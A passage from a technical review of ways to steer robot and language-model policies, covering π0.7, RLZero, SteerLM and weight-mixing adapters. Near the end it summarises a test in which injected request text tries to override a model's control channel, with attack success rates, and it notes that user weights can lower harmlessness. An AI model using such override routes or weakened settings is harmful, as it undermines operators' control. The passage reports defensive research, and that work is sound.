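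Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, combine several of these inputs. π0.7 is a robot model with about 5 billion parameters, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. It takes camera images, joint positions and a prompt, and computes the next 50 movement commands. The prompt can contain:

- text that names the whole task, such as "peel vegetables", and the current step, such as "pick up the peeler"
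- up to three subgoal images, which show how the scene should look to each camera shortly afterwards
- labels for the length of the episode, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake

As in the company's earlier π*0.6, the labels let the model learn from failed attempts without copying them. Software measures each recorded episode's length, and people score its quality and mark mistakes. Training randomly leaves out parts of the prompt, so the robot can work with any subset of them.

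To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained a version without them. It did worse at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, with the largest gap in successes per hour. They also trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. With labels, the robot improved as they added poorer recordings, but without labels the extra data sometimes made it worse.

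These tests show that the labels help the robot perform well, but not that an operator can use them to slow the robot down, because at run time the researchers always requested the highest quality, no mistakes and an episode shorter than 85 percent of those recorded for the task. They sometimes also strengthened the labels' effect by computing the movement with and without them and exaggerating the difference.

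An operator with a box of glasses could request a long episode instead. A label of 8,000 steps means 160 seconds on a robot that takes 50 steps per second. But slow recordings often contain more mistakes, so the robot might take longer by fumbling. Requesting high quality as well should help if the data contain enough episodes that are both slow and careful. The label also covers the whole episode, so it can't limit speed only while the robot is holding the box.

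A subgoal image of the gripper around the fridge handle shows where and how to grip it, which the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out. For the glasses, an image could show one gripper on each side of a level box. It couldn't specify the pace, because the training images showed the scene at varying times ahead, so the same image fits a quick or a slow approach.

The images made the most difference when the text was unusual or went against the robot's training data:

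- On short new tasks, such as spinning a desk fan, the robot did about equally well with text alone and with images.
- Images improved its response to indirect requests, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup".
- When the researchers asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, images were essential. All the recordings of this task went from the fridge to the microwave.
- Images also helped a pair of large industrial arms fold shirts, although no folding data came from those arms. With images, the arms succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time.

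Another model, with 14 billion parameters, generates these pictures from the current camera views, the labels and the text for the current step, so the operator doesn't have to find or draw them. The model makes a new set when the step changes or after four seconds. Each set takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

An operator can therefore write a sentence and still get the benefit of an image. The image model learned from web images and videos as well as robot recordings, so it can generate images of situations that the robot data lack. A person could also look at the generated image to see what the robot is about to attempt, but would have only a few seconds to object.

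### Commands at several levels of detail

Written commands can be more or less specific. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a real robot arm on six kinds of command: whole tasks, subtasks, small motions such as "move left", paths for the gripper, points in the camera image, and combinations of these. Software generated nearly 2 million such commands for a dataset that had 38,000 task descriptions.

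The researchers then had a person direct the arm, changing the command at most once every two seconds. The arm completed nearly every task when all six kinds of command were available. It did less well with only one kind, but always better than with the original task description alone.

The best kind of command depended on the problem. Points and paths worked best with unfamiliar objects, because they didn't rely on the object's name. Motion commands worked best for tasks involving spatial relations, and were the best kind overall. Task and subtask descriptions were never the best kind, but they were reliable for familiar parts of a job.

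A vision-language model, which takes images and text, could also choose the commands. On tasks with several steps, it did better with all six kinds of command than when Chen and colleagues limited it to subtask commands. In one trial, the arm kept reaching for a toy vegetable instead of a hammer. The model identified the error and commanded the arm to move right and up, towards the hammer's handle. With subtask commands alone, it could only have repeated "reach for the hammer".

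Pixel coordinates in a command are written as text but work much like a goal state. The operator of the robot with the glasses could use them to specify where to grip the box. None of the six kinds directly sets speed or force, so following "do not hurry" would still depend on the policy having learned those words.

### From a sentence to a task vector

Policies that follow task vectors usually train without any text, so a sentence has to pass through a translator first. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, do this in three steps for simulated bodies:

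1. A video model generates a short film from a description such as "walk using three legs".
2. For each frame, software finds the most similar image in the agent's recorded experience and looks up the body's state at that moment. It compares several successive frames at a time, so that movement counts as well as posture.
3. The software averages the learned features of those states. The result is the task vector, which goes to a policy trained with the forward-backward method.

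The researchers tried 25 descriptions, each with five training seeds, and asked the language model GPT-4o to compare videos of the results with those of a baseline agent. RLZero won 83.2 percent of the comparisons, while GenRL, a method that trains a new policy for each description, won 76.8 percent. The difference is 8 wins in 125, judged by a model rather than people. The difference in speed is much clearer, with RLZero taking about 25 seconds per description and GenRL taking three to five hours.

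The operator can also give the agent a video instead of a description, even if the body in the video differs from the agent's. A simulated humanoid copied short clips of a karate kick, a cartwheel and a cat doing a handstand.

The generated film may show the wrong movement, particularly for complex requests, and rewording a request can change the result. The image search can match images by their background, or confuse the simulated walker's head with its legs because they look alike. Averaging the features also discards the order of events, so a single vector can't represent "lift the box, then put it down".

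Sikchi and colleagues also trained a small network to map text directly to a task vector. This avoids the slow image search, but the win rate on the walker fell from 91.4 to 65.7 percent. The operator also has no film to inspect, and a person can't interpret the numbers in a task vector.

A language model can also write the reward as code. Earlier systems that inferred rewards from language had to train an agent on each reward, whereas a policy that follows task vectors needs only a new vector. For the box of glasses, the code might give 1 point for every step in which the box is level and moves slower than 0.3 metres per second. The operator can read that limit and change it to 0.2.

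This code also contains a mistake. A robot that picks up the box and stands still gets the maximum reward, because nothing in the reward depends on the table. The operator could spot this by reading the code or by checking which recorded movements score highest.

The table lists where errors can enter on either route.

| Step | Possible error | What the operator can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to film | The film shows the wrong movement | The film |
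| Film to recorded states | The search matches the wrong posture | Each frame beside its match |
| Sentence to reward code | The code leaves out a condition | The code, and its scores for sample movements |
| States or scores to task vector | The features can't express the request | The fitted reward beside the intended one |
| Task vector to behavior | The policy never learned the movement | A trial run in a simulator |

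A good film or correct code doesn't guarantee good behavior, since the last two steps can still fail. But an operator who checks each stage can tell whether to rephrase the sentence, edit the reward or use a different policy.

### Numerical settings on language models

Language models already take written instructions, so they can show what numerical scores add. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets users set attributes such as helpfulness and humor. A second model scores the training answers on each attribute, and the language model learns to produce answers that fit the scores. *HelpSteer* (2023) uses a scale from 0 to 4. As with the decision transformer, learning from labeled examples doesn't ensure that a new answer matches the request. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points this out and adds a training stage to bring answers closer to the requested values.

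In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) write target rewards into the prompt, and the model obtains higher rewards when higher ones are requested. Other methods use preference weights to set the balance between objectives. In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues train one model that can trade off several objectives at run time. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that put the weights in the prompt from methods that use them to change the network's parameters, and adds an adjustable level of risk.

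Where the user's numerical weights are applied makes a large difference. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) trained a small set of additional parameters for each objective and mixed these sets in proportion to the user's weights. They tested eleven settings between helpfulness and harmlessness on a 9-billion-parameter model.

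| Measure | Weights in the prompt | Weights mix parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Range of helpfulness scores | 0.30 | 1.93 |
| Range of harmlessness scores | 0.38 | 1.98 |
| Steps where more weight lowered the score | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The wider range creates a risk because a user can turn harmlessness down. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful answers and restricting them where necessary.

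The settings work poorly outside the range used in training. When the researchers trained the same design only at equal weights and tested it at all eleven settings, the two ranges shrank to 0.12 and 0.17. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found that the best training range also depends on the objectives. They put weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training mostly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it left few usable trade-offs between humor and helpfulness. Training on weights closer to the extremes restored them. Yang and colleagues suggest that their model could follow targets above those in its data, but their evidence comes from tests with one reward at a time.

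### A separate control or a layer beneath language

One view is that operators will use language, and that goals and task vectors will serve mainly as internal formats. Few people want to enter 29 joint angles by hand, and many can't write a reward function. π0.7's images and RLZero's vectors can both be generated from a sentence. A second network, rather than an operator, set the preference weights for the robot dog that carried loose boxes.

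The opposing view is that numbers give an operator more precision than sentences do. A person can set the Go2's three weights directly, repeat a setting exactly and measure how energy use changes. An instruction such as "save some energy" would leave the amount to the robot. None of these studies gave one robot the same request as a sentence, a set of weights and a reward, so it is still unknown how much precision an operator gains in practice.

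A separate input may also be harder for other people to override. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a control channel outside its text. The channel takes a list of features, from a vocabulary of 844, that the coming text should or shouldn't have. The part of the model that writes text can read the channel but can't change it.

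The researchers set the channel to make the model include a given concept in its answers. They then added text to the user's request to try to remove the concept. In one test, the model kept 92 percent of its original score for expressing the concept. Two other models of similar size, which received the concept as an ordinary instruction, kept 26 and 19 percent.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because neither of those models had special training for this kind of steering. Another model, fine-tuned to follow such instructions in its prompt, kept 85 percent. The two designs differed more under a stronger attack, which defeated the instruction for 21 of 47 concepts in the fine-tuned model but only 2 of 37 in the model with the separate channel. The channel offers much less protection against an attacker who can alter the model's internal values.

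Castillo and colleagues also built a translator that turns a one-sentence description into settings for the channel. With it, the model kept 88 percent of its score in the first test. An operator can therefore use language and still keep the control separate from the rest of the text. This separation would give less protection if the translator also read text from other people, as a robot's language model might when it reads a label on a box.

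The two views are also compatible for the robot with the glasses. A language model could turn "do not hurry" into a reward with a speed limit of 0.3 metres per second. If the robot then moved too slowly, the operator could ask it to go "a bit faster" and let the language model choose the new limit, or set the limit to 0.4 directly.
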